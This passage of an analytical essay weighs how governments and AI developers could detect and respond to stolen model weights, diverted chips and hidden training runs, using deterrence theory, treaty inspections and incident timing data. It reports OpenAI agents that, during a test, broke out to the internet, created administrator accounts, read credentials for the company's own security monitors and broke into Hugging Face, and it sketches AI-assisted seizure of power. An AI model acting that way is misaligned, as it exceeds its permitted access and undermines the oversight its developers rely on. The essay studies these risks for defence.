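Commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June, and it opened on 30 August 1963. It carried written messages, which were easier to translate accurately than speech.

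The hotline worked well when both sides wanted to avoid a misunderstanding. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft to help it. Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow why the planes were flying, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the Americans were joining the war. But the hotline couldn't ensure that either side told the truth. When President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops.

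A hotline also fails if the other side does not answer. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but when the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, China declined.

The closest precedent for handling theft between states is the agreement Xi and President Obama reached in September 2015. Each promised that his government would not steal trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage, and they set up regular talks with a hotline for problems. The security company FireEye reported the next year that it had seen fewer intrusions from China, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials said China had broken its promise.

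The 2015 promise was clearer than anything in the 2026 texts because it named a forbidden act. But it covered only theft for commercial advantage, so an intelligence service that stole a model for its own analysts or armed forces could say it had kept the promise.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government could instead rely on threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

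Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states have a strong reason to stop a rival from building AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. If the rival kept control of the AI, it would have power over them, and if it lost control, the AI might threaten everybody. A state that knows this should expect sabotage and not make the attempt. The three think that the major AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

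Rivals could act with increasing force:

1. They spy on the project to learn how far it has got.
2. They covertly sabotage training, for example by corrupting the run.
3. They openly attack the data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant by computer.
4. They bomb the data centre, which the paper thinks will probably be unnecessary.
5. They threaten something else the state values, or begin wider hostilities.

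The paper also suggests that, to keep this arrangement stable, states should explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let others verify what the sites are used for.

The threat has to be very reliable to deter anyone. Suppose *p* is the chance that a project succeeds despite sabotage, *V* the value of success and *C* the cost of being sabotaged. The attempt is worthwhile if

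***p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.**

If a state values dominance at 50 times what it would lose from a wrecked project, even a 2 per cent chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Nuclear deterrence threatens a loss so large that almost no prize could justify risking it, whereas sabotage mainly threatens the project, and the state can try again. MAIM rests on the premise that dominance would be enormously valuable, which also makes attempts at it harder to deter. A credible threat of wider war would raise *C*, but it would also make a mistake far more damaging.

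The proposal's early critics included Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND; Oscar Delaney of IAPS, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025); and David Abecassis of MIRI, in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

**Unclear red lines.** A bid for AI dominance may look like ordinary progress for years, unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, identifies AI research done by AI systems with no people involved as the most worrying activity, because it might suddenly become very fast. But a company can automate a quarter of its research, then half, then nine-tenths, without any step obviously justifying sabotage. The paper says that states can clarify the line by talking, and that deterrence has often worked with somewhat vague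 lines. That is true of some military threats, but a vague line is more dangerous when both sides cross parts of it every month in the normal course of business.

**Poor visibility.** A state can't respond to progress it doesn't see. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that rivals may miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. MAIM's defenders reply that large projects employ many people, use software that spies can break into and need data centres that satellites can photograph. The security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic support that reply for American developers. But deterrence has to work in both directions, and these failures provide little evidence about how well American spies can observe Chinese developers.

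A state that expects an attack can put its chips underground or spread them over many places. The defenders answer that this is slow and expensive, and that an attacker can target the power supply or the software instead. They are probably right about the largest projects today, but their answer will get weaker if training across many small sites becomes practical.

Better security has a similar effect. A developer that reached RAND's SL5 would be much harder to steal from, and also much harder for a foreign state to spy on or sabotage. A government can't fully protect its weights and still leave its rivals confident that they could stop its projects.

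If a project will be out of reach once its owner moves it underground next year, a rival has to decide whether to attack this year, when it knows less. If the rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the project is a bid for dominance, it must also accept a 70 per cent chance of attacking something else. The project's owner, knowing this, has a reason to hurry and to hide more. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends that states begin with the mildest sabotage and allow verification, which would reduce the pressure to strike early. It also argues that the alternatives are worse, since an unrestrained race has the same dangers and no means of slowing it.

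That last reply is their best, but it supports MAIM more as a description of what frightened states might do than as a plan. MAIM works best if states agree on the line, can see each other's projects and have time to check. A treaty tries to provide these conditions directly.

### Demanding an inspection

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a state that suspects another member raises its concern with that state and with the agreement's technical body, which asks for an explanation. The technical body also collects intelligence from members and can have a suspected site inspected at short notice. If someone is still trying to build superintelligent AI, members may take "protective actions". These begin with measures such as trade restrictions and can escalate to sabotage and military force.

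The draft therefore ends with much the same threat as MAIM, but members would have agreed in advance on what is forbidden, and inspectors would usually have looked before anyone attacked. The last step is still the weakest, because a state with nuclear weapons is unlikely to accept an attack on its data centres as lawful enforcement just because it signed a text that allowed it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already has challenge inspections. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. The treaty's executive council can stop an inspection it considers abusive only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors land, and must let them into the area they asked to see within 108 hours of landing. The host can cover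 equipment or switch off screens to protect unrelated secrets, as long as it tries to settle the concern another way.

Five days would be enough to delete files at a hidden data centre but not to remove the cooling towers and power lines. Inspectors could therefore establish that the site existed, though perhaps not what was trained there.

No state requested a challenge inspection in at least the first 28 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, even when governments publicly accused others of keeping chemical weapons. A government that requests one must reveal some of its evidence, and if the inspectors find nothing, it is embarrassed and the suspect appears innocent. It may also expect the suspect to demand an inspection in return. MIRI's draft reduces this problem a little by letting the technical body request the visit instead of the accuser.

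Inspections would be harder to start under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not in force, than under the chemical convention. At least 30 of the test-ban treaty's 51 council members would have to vote for an inspection, whereas an inspection under the chemical convention goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Many members of an AI treaty would depend on American or Chinese technology and might prefer to abstain, so the choice between these rules could determine whether any inspection took place.

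An AI treaty of this kind looks remote. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" AI regulation and would not allow it, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had already said that the dialogue with China must not drift towards global governance, according to Stan. China says it wants the United Nations to play a central role, but accepting foreign inspectors in its data centres would be much harder.

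Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders did agree in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Evidently, the two governments find it harder to agree on verification than on the principle.

### When inspectors find a violation

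Nuclear safeguards have the most developed procedure for handling violations. Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The board tells the state to correct the violation and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The IAEA can cut its assistance to the state, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

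Iran's case shows how long this can take:

| Date | What happened | Months since the public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | An Iranian opposition group reveals undeclared nuclear sites, including Natanz | 0 |
| 24 September 2005 | The board finds Iran in non-compliance | 37 |
| 4 February 2006 | The board votes to report Iran to the Security Council | 42 |
| 31 July 2006 | The Council demands that Iran stop enriching uranium | 47 |
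| 23 December 2006 | The Council imposes its first sanctions | 52 |

Inspectors had described serious breaches by late 2003, so lack of evidence explains only part of the delay. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and didn't want to give up their best threat, referral to the UN Security Council, too soon. Even after finding Iran non-compliant, the IAEA's board waited more than four months before voting to refer the case. The board's members decided when to apply the statute's reporting rule, even though its wording makes reporting sound automatic.

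A similar procedure for AI would have a worse problem, because the United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council and either can veto sanctions. The Council could act against a smaller state that hid a data centre, or against a criminal group's hosts, but not against the two countries most able to build frontier AI in secret. This is presumably one reason MIRI's draft lets members act for themselves.

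### How much doubt is acceptable

Governments also have to decide how much undetected cheating they are willing to risk. In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but at a distance a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake. The Western states therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors.

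The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow a year. The Americans originally asked for about 20 and had come down to seven by early 1963, partly because their instruments had improved. The Soviet Union offered two or three and regarded more as an excuse for spying.

A simple example shows why those numbers mattered. Suppose 100 unexplained tremors occur in a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random.

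| Inspections a year | Chance of catching at least one secret test |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27% |
| 7 | 53% |
| 20 | 90% |

A seismologist can calculate these percentages, but which of them is good enough depends on how much harm a few secret tests would do, how much a cheating state would fear being caught, and how many secrets inspectors would see. An American senator who expected the Soviets to cheat might reject even a 90 per cent chance of detection, while a Soviet general might want no visits at all, let alone three.

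In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect each other's tests there from outside, so the treaty needed no inspections. It left underground testing legal, and both superpowers continued it for decades, but the treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout.

States negotiating over AI would face the same kind of choice. They might have to settle whether 5 per cent or only 1 per cent of a country's chip-hours could go unexplained, and how many unannounced visits each side must accept. If they couldn't agree, they could start with what is easiest to check from outside, such as the largest data centres, and leave small sites for later. This would at least make the largest secret projects harder to run.

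## Whether a response can arrive in time

A response succeeds only if detection, confirmation, decision and action together take less time than the thief needs. Published incidents provide rough times for most of these stages, with the best data on detection, but few of these incidents involved AI weights.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Security investigators call the time between a break-in and its discovery "dwell time". The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, gives a median of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. That is still much shorter than the 2015 median of 146 days reported by Fixed Intel, a site that reposts security news.

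Spies stay hidden for much longer than most intruders. The median time before discovery was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies on their government's behalf. The figure for these workers is the closest public measure of how long disloyal insiders stay hidden. Intrusions with a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so in more than half of the espionage cases such a company would have deleted its record of the break-in before discovering it.

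Each median implies a daily chance of detection, assuming that chance is constant. The last two columns apply it to a copy of Mistral's Large 4 leaving at 1 megabyte a second, first uncompressed and then compressed.

| Kind of intrusion | Median time undetected | Chance of detection per day | Chance of catching a 12-day copy | Chance of catching a 42-hour copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 14 days | 4.8% | 45% | 8% |
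| Espionage | 122 days | 0.6% | 7% | 1% |

The best spies probably stay undetected for longer than Mandiant's figures indicate, because Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody found. But dwell time also includes the weeks an intruder spends looking around before taking anything, and copying a terabyte is much easier to notice than an intruder's mere presence. An alarm on outgoing data might catch a spy on the first day of copying, even after four months undetected.

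Companies are getting better at finding intruders themselves. They were the first to notice in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases, up from 43 per cent in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34 per cent, and in the other 14 per cent the attackers announced themselves, as extortionists do. A thief who wants to keep the theft of a model secret won't do that. Excluding those cases, companies found the intruders themselves about 60 per cent of the time.

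### Five cases

The table gives a low and a high value for each stage. M means the time was measured in a real incident of roughly the same kind, I means it was inferred by calculation or from a different kind of case, and A means it was assumed.

| Case | Completion | Detection | Confirmation | Decision | Action | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights copied over a network | 18 min (I) to 12 days (I) | 19 min (M) to 122 days (M) | 10 min (A) to 34 days (I) | 10 min (A) to 8 days (I) | 1 min (A) to 9 hours (M) | 40 min to 164 days |
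| Weights carried out by an insider | 1 hour (A) to 12 months (I) | 2 days (I) to 12 months (I) | 1 hour (A) to 5 days (M) | 10 min (A) to 4 days (I) | 10 min (A) to 1 day (A) | 2 days to over 12 months |
| Chips diverted over months | 3 weeks (I) to 17 months (I) | 1 day (A) to 7 months (I) | 1 week (A) to 3 months (I) | 1 day (A) to 60 days (A) | 1 day (A) to never (I) | 10 days to never |
| Hidden training run | 14 days (I) to 4 years (I) | 1 month (A) to 2 years (A) | 5 days (I) to 37 months (I) | 1 week (A) to 15 months (I) | 1 week (A) to 6 months (A) | 7 weeks to 7 years |
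| Developer's own compute misused | 3 days (M) to 145 days (I) | 1 day (M) to 11 days (M) | 1 hour (A) to 1 day (M) | 10 min (A) to 8 days (I) | 3 hours (A) to 9 days (M) | 28 hours to 29 days |

For the network copy, time is measured from the break-in. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports one intrusion in which data began leaving within four minutes. Copying an uncompressed Large 4 over a 10-gigabit connection would take another 14 minutes. iXBT, a Russian technology site, reports that intruders got into the ticket system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) in September 2026 and left the rest of the attack to AI agents. The staff noticed after 19 minutes, took 19 hours to prepare a first response and needed 9 more hours to contain the attack. Fireworks took 34 days to tell its customers that models were affected. OpenAI left a misused server running for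 eight days after the first alarm.

The insider row is based on the two best-documented cases, the Google engineer's uploads over a year and the recorder in OpenAI's conference room. An insider should be able to fill a drive and leave the building within an hour.

The largest alleged transfer of chips in the Super Micro case took three weeks. The transfer and the example training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on those chips would take 17 months in total. Seven months passed before an inspector found stand-ins in place of the servers. Action may never succeed, because American officials can't collect chips from China.

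The estimates for the hidden training run are the weakest. Its inspection and sanction times come from chemical and nuclear treaties, and both detection times are guesses. The lower one is optimistic, since Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the verification methods they studied need years of research before anyone can use them. MIRI discusses estimating completion time by having international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they think a covert one has. The MIRI researcher who describes the idea has mixed feelings about it, because the shadow project would itself be building dangerous AI.

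The last row has the best measurements, which come from OpenAI's report on its agents. In June an alarm came one day after the agents took over an internal server. In July it came 11 days after they reached the internet, and by then they had broken into Hugging Face. Containment began within hours of the investigation on 20 July. OpenAI had locked down the weights of the model family involved by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still in use. The 145-day figure is for someone secretly using 10,000 chips at a large site, after better algorithms had cut the example run to a tenth.

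Even the fastest response is too slow to stop the fastest theft in three of the table's five rows. The network copy takes 18 minutes and the response 40, the insider theft takes an hour and the response two days, and the hidden run takes two weeks and the response seven. The fastest response is in time for misused compute and diverted chips, though with chips it mainly stops later shipments. The slowest response can stop the slowest attempt only for misused compute. No organisation is likely to have every low value or every high one at once, so most real cases would fall between the totals.

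Response time also depends on when the count starts. By about 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. Containment began 55 days later. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### What a thief can do with one server

After the thief copies the weights, the time left to respond depends on what the thief wants to do with them. A server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole 1.05-terabyte model with 486 gigabytes free. Each task uses some of that free memory to store what the model has read and written. Assuming a long task takes 10 gigabytes, the server can run 48 at once.

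Running 10,000 tasks at once would take about 210 such servers, or 1,700 chips. Training a successor takes far more. The costs below use the earlier assumption of $2 per chip-hour, which may be low for the newest chips.

| Use of the stolen model | Chips | Rough cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 48 long tasks at once | 8 | $400 |
| 10,000 long tasks at once | 1,700 | $80,000 |
| Training a successor in 145 days | 100,000 H100s | $4.8 million |

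The middle row is worryingly affordable for a major criminal group. In RAND's scheme, such a group has up to $1 million for an operation, which would pay for 10,000 simultaneous tasks for 12 days. The 1,700 chips needed would draw about 2.5 megawatts at the power use per chip of xAI's Colossus data centre, well below the size at which satellites can reliably detect a site. The thief would still have to find someone willing to rent out the chips, or take over other people's machines.

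One server is enough for harms that depend more on the model's knowledge or skill than on the number of copies. A small team could use it to look for flaws in one company's software, get advice on making a biological weapon, or write convincing frauds aimed at a few rich victims. The developer would no longer see the misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic was able to ban and report accounts that had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons work partly because Claude runs on systems Anthropic oversees.

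Other harms need hundreds of servers or more, such as attacking thousands of networks at once, monitoring a whole population's messages, or doing the work of a large research laboratory.

The one-server harms are complete within hours of the copy leaving if the thief already has a suitable server and knows how to run the model. A heavily compressed copy would take longer because repairing it requires further training on about a billion tokens. Training normally needs about six operations per parameter per token, which for Large 4 comes to 6.3 × 10²¹ operations, or about 44 hours on 100 H100s. It would take less time if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do.

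Even if the developer fails to respond in time, the harm comes later, when someone uses the stolen model. A biological weapon also requires materials, laboratory skill and probably months of work, so police and health agencies would still have time to act, but a software attack could follow within a day.

### The case for a fast seizure

Pessimists think AI will make theft and its consequences too fast for any procedure. They have the most evidence for intrusion. CrowdStrike measures how long criminals who break into one machine take to spread to another. The average was almost two hours in 2018, according to iXBT. It fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds.

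Attackers also take data sooner than they used to. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), based on more than 750 incidents, reports that the fastest attackers took data 72 minutes after first gaining access. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies that this figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions, and that it was 285 minutes a year earlier. CrowdStrike used to recommend that defenders detect a threat in one minute, investigate it in ten and remove it in 60. Done one after another, these steps take 71 minutes, so a team that met all three targets would have finished one minute before the 72-minute mark.

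It is less clear how much of the change in 2025 was due to AI. Palo Alto Networks says AI is shortening the timeline. But *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) says Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most still came from ordinary human and system failures. Criminals have also become better organised. The group that breaks in now often hands over to a second group within seconds, because the two have arranged it beforehand.

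The evidence from 2026 is stronger:

- An AI agent attacked a decoy system at Amazon from start to finish in 12 minutes and 42 seconds, and made no syntax errors in 94 recorded events.
- In a campaign against Argentine medical organisations, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked it. Within another 17 minutes it had taken five scrambled passwords from a central server.
- CrowdStrike estimates that agents can issue about 1,500 commands an hour, whereas a person manages a few dozen. It recorded three times as many intrusions involving agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first, although the half-year was not over when iXBT reported this in November.
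- DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software* describes 27 cases of password-stealing malware between April and September. The attackers logged in eight minutes after infection, on average.

Coker (2026), in *Microsoft* for Infosecurity Magazine, reports that Microsoft has concluded that attackers now have the advantage. All of these companies sell security products or services and benefit from alarming numbers. The victims in their data were also mostly ordinary organisations, and reaching guarded weights should take longer than reaching a hospital's passwords. Still, the trend is the same in every set of figures, and the times are already shorter than most organisations need to hold a meeting.

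Encryption may also protect less than it used to. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the NSA called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, but said in a joint statement with other officials that the risk was not immediate or widespread. If that changes, a thief might be able to open an encrypted backup stolen years earlier.

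The second argument is that a stolen model could speed up the thief's own AI research so much that nobody could catch up. Rosen and Covino put China's AI seven to eight months behind the American frontier and say that estimated model performance doubles every four months. A theft would then close a gap of almost a factor of four in a day. The thief's own developers would have reached the same level in seven or eight months anyway, so the gain fades unless the thief builds on it. To get ahead, the thief would have to do research faster than the victim, who has the same model and usually more chips.

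That could happen if AI systems came to do most of the research and most useful ideas needed little compute. Rosen and Covino think fully automated researchers may exist within several years. MIRI cites early evidence that many recent advances used few chips, though some ideas can only be shown to work in large training runs. The argument is therefore worth taking seriously for the next few years, but it does not show that a theft in 2026 would decide anything within days.

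The third argument is that AI could help someone seize power. Taking over a government or a company normally requires many helpers, such as soldiers, clerks and engineers, and any of them may refuse or expose the plan. Thousands of capable AI agents could replace some of these people. An insider at a developer would not even have to steal the model, because the weights and the chips are already in one place, which is why the timing table includes its last row. An insider with the authority to switch off alarms could make all the table's detection times much longer.

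No public case shows anybody attempting this. The nearest evidence is of the access gained by OpenAI's agents, which created 22 administrator accounts. Axios reports that the 956 secrets they could read included credentials for sensors belonging to the company's own security monitoring tool. An attacker with such credentials might try to stop the tool from detecting the attack. However, the agents were trying to solve a test, and getting control of part of a company's cloud is much easier than getting an army to follow orders.

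### What slows a thief down

Sceptics reply that a thief needs physical things that cannot be copied. Training a successor to Large 4 takes 100,000 chips for months, however quickly the weights were stolen, and buying or seizing those chips takes time and attracts attention. A reader asked MIRI how its proposed agreement would stop a drug cartel from building superhuman AI with chips that had become useless to legal owners. MIRI answered that chips would still have a legal market, that governments would crack down on smuggling, and that few people have the knowledge. That answer is reasonable for training but weaker for running a stolen model, which takes far fewer chips and much less skill.

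Criminals can also use other people's computers. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack agent that the security company Symantec caught with a decoy. The agent looked for AI models that owners had left open to the internet and used them, at the owners' expense, to plan break-ins for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. Hijacking gives attackers access to models that are already running, so it is less help to somebody who has to load a stolen trillion-parameter model onto a suitable server. But it shows that a limit on buying or renting chips won't prevent small-scale harm.

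A thief also needs time to fit the stolen model into an organisation. A spy agency that wanted to use it on secret files would need software to run it, people who know its quirks, and some assurance that nobody had tampered with it. A government ministry would take longer. There are no good measurements of this delay for stolen models, and an agency that already runs similar models might need only days. It seems unwise to count on a capable state needing much longer than that.

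An operation can also take days even when one step is fast. Dubach puts the first recovered action in the Hugging Face attack at 02:28 on 9 July, and the agents had full control of a machine outside OpenAI by 04:01. They did not get into Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July. That left four days in which somebody could have stopped them.

Defenders can also use AI, and it can help them most with detection and confirmation. After the attack, OpenAI ran its products' automatic review system on a sample of the agents' actions and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. Because this test used a known case, it is little evidence of how many false alarms the system would raise in a normal week. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days.

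Attacks by agents can also leave recognisable bursts of activity, and many succeed through basic security gaps, according to PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond*. Palo Alto Networks found that misconfigured systems or gaps in security coverage had materially helped the attacker in more than 90 per cent of its cases. A developer can close many such gaps with existing security measures.

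Defenders have not yet become faster at every stage, though. Verizon, an American telecoms company, found that the median time to fully fix a flaw that attackers were already exploiting rose from 32 days to 43 in 2026. At DIVD, detection took about 1 per cent of the total response time. The rest was spent deciding what to do and doing it, which faster detection would not have sped up.

Pessimists are right that the weights could be gone before a person reads the alert, if the connection is fast and nothing blocks the transfer automatically. They have a much weaker case that a response would come too late to prevent a lasting seizure of power, because that takes more chips, people and time than stealing weights. Attacks that could be run on a few hundred servers fall between these two cases, and their outcome depends a good deal on preparation.

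### Which change gains the most time

This calculation repeats the first row of the timing table with DIVD's measured response time of 28.3 hours. If the thief needs 72 minutes to reach the data and then sends out the 151-gigabyte compressed copy of Large 4 at 10 megabytes a second, the theft takes 5.4 hours in total, and the response comes about 23 hours too late. Each line below starts from this scenario.

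| Change | Completion | Response | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 hours | 28.3 hours | No |
| Slow the theft: cap of 1 megabyte a second | 43 hours | 28.3 hours | Yes |
| Detect it sooner: 1 minute instead of 19 | 5.4 hours | 28 hours | No |
| Delegate authority: confirm and decide in 20 minutes instead of 19 hours | 5.4 hours | 9.7 hours | No |
| Delegate authority and prepare a block that takes 1 minute | 5.4 hours | 40 minutes | Yes |
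| Limit the next step: keep large compute from the thief for 30 days | 5.4 hours for one-server harms, 30 days for larger ones | 28.3 hours | Only for larger harms |

Slowing the theft comes first because no other single change saves the weights. It also gives every later stage more time, even if something goes wrong, such as a duty officer sleeping through the alert. However, a tenfold lower cap would interfere more with the service and with research.

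Delegating authority matters less than the cap in the long run, but a developer should do it first. On its own, it still leaves nine hours of containment, which is too long. Combined with a block built and tested beforehand, it cuts the response to about an eighth of the time the thief needs, whereas under the lower cap the response still takes about two-thirds of that time. It also requires little more than a written rule and a few rehearsals. However, delegation can't fully replace the cap. With a 10-gigabit connection and the four-minute intruder, the copy is complete after 18 minutes, one minute before DIVD's staff would have noticed anything.

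Faster detection ranks third here only because 19 minutes is already fast. If the copying went unnoticed for 122 days, neither delegation nor a better block would matter, and a cap would have to be about 14 kilobytes a second to make the copy take that long. Detection therefore ranks first against a patient intelligence service. The most promising method is a tripwire on the total volume of outgoing data, since even a well-hidden thief has to move the file. Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen has also argued that developers need access to the government's classified threat assessments, which could show them what a particular service's intrusions look like. Rosen and Covino propose an exchange through which model and cloud companies would help each other spot attacking agents.

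Of the four responses to stolen weights, limiting what the thief can do next comes last because it does nothing about a single server. But it is the only one that helps after the copy has left, and 30 days would be enough for software makers to fix at least some of the flaws the model might find.

The order changes for the other cases. With diverted chips, a daily location signal could cut detection from seven months to a day, far more than any other change could save. Limiting chips beforehand works well against a hidden training run because the run is slow. A violator with 10,000 chips instead of 100,000 needs four years instead of 145 days, which is longer than even Iran's 52-month case took to reach its first formal finding. For misused compute, the decision mattered most in OpenAI's case. If its responders had stopped the cyber tests on 27 June and kept them stopped until they understood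 the message board, the agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face in July.
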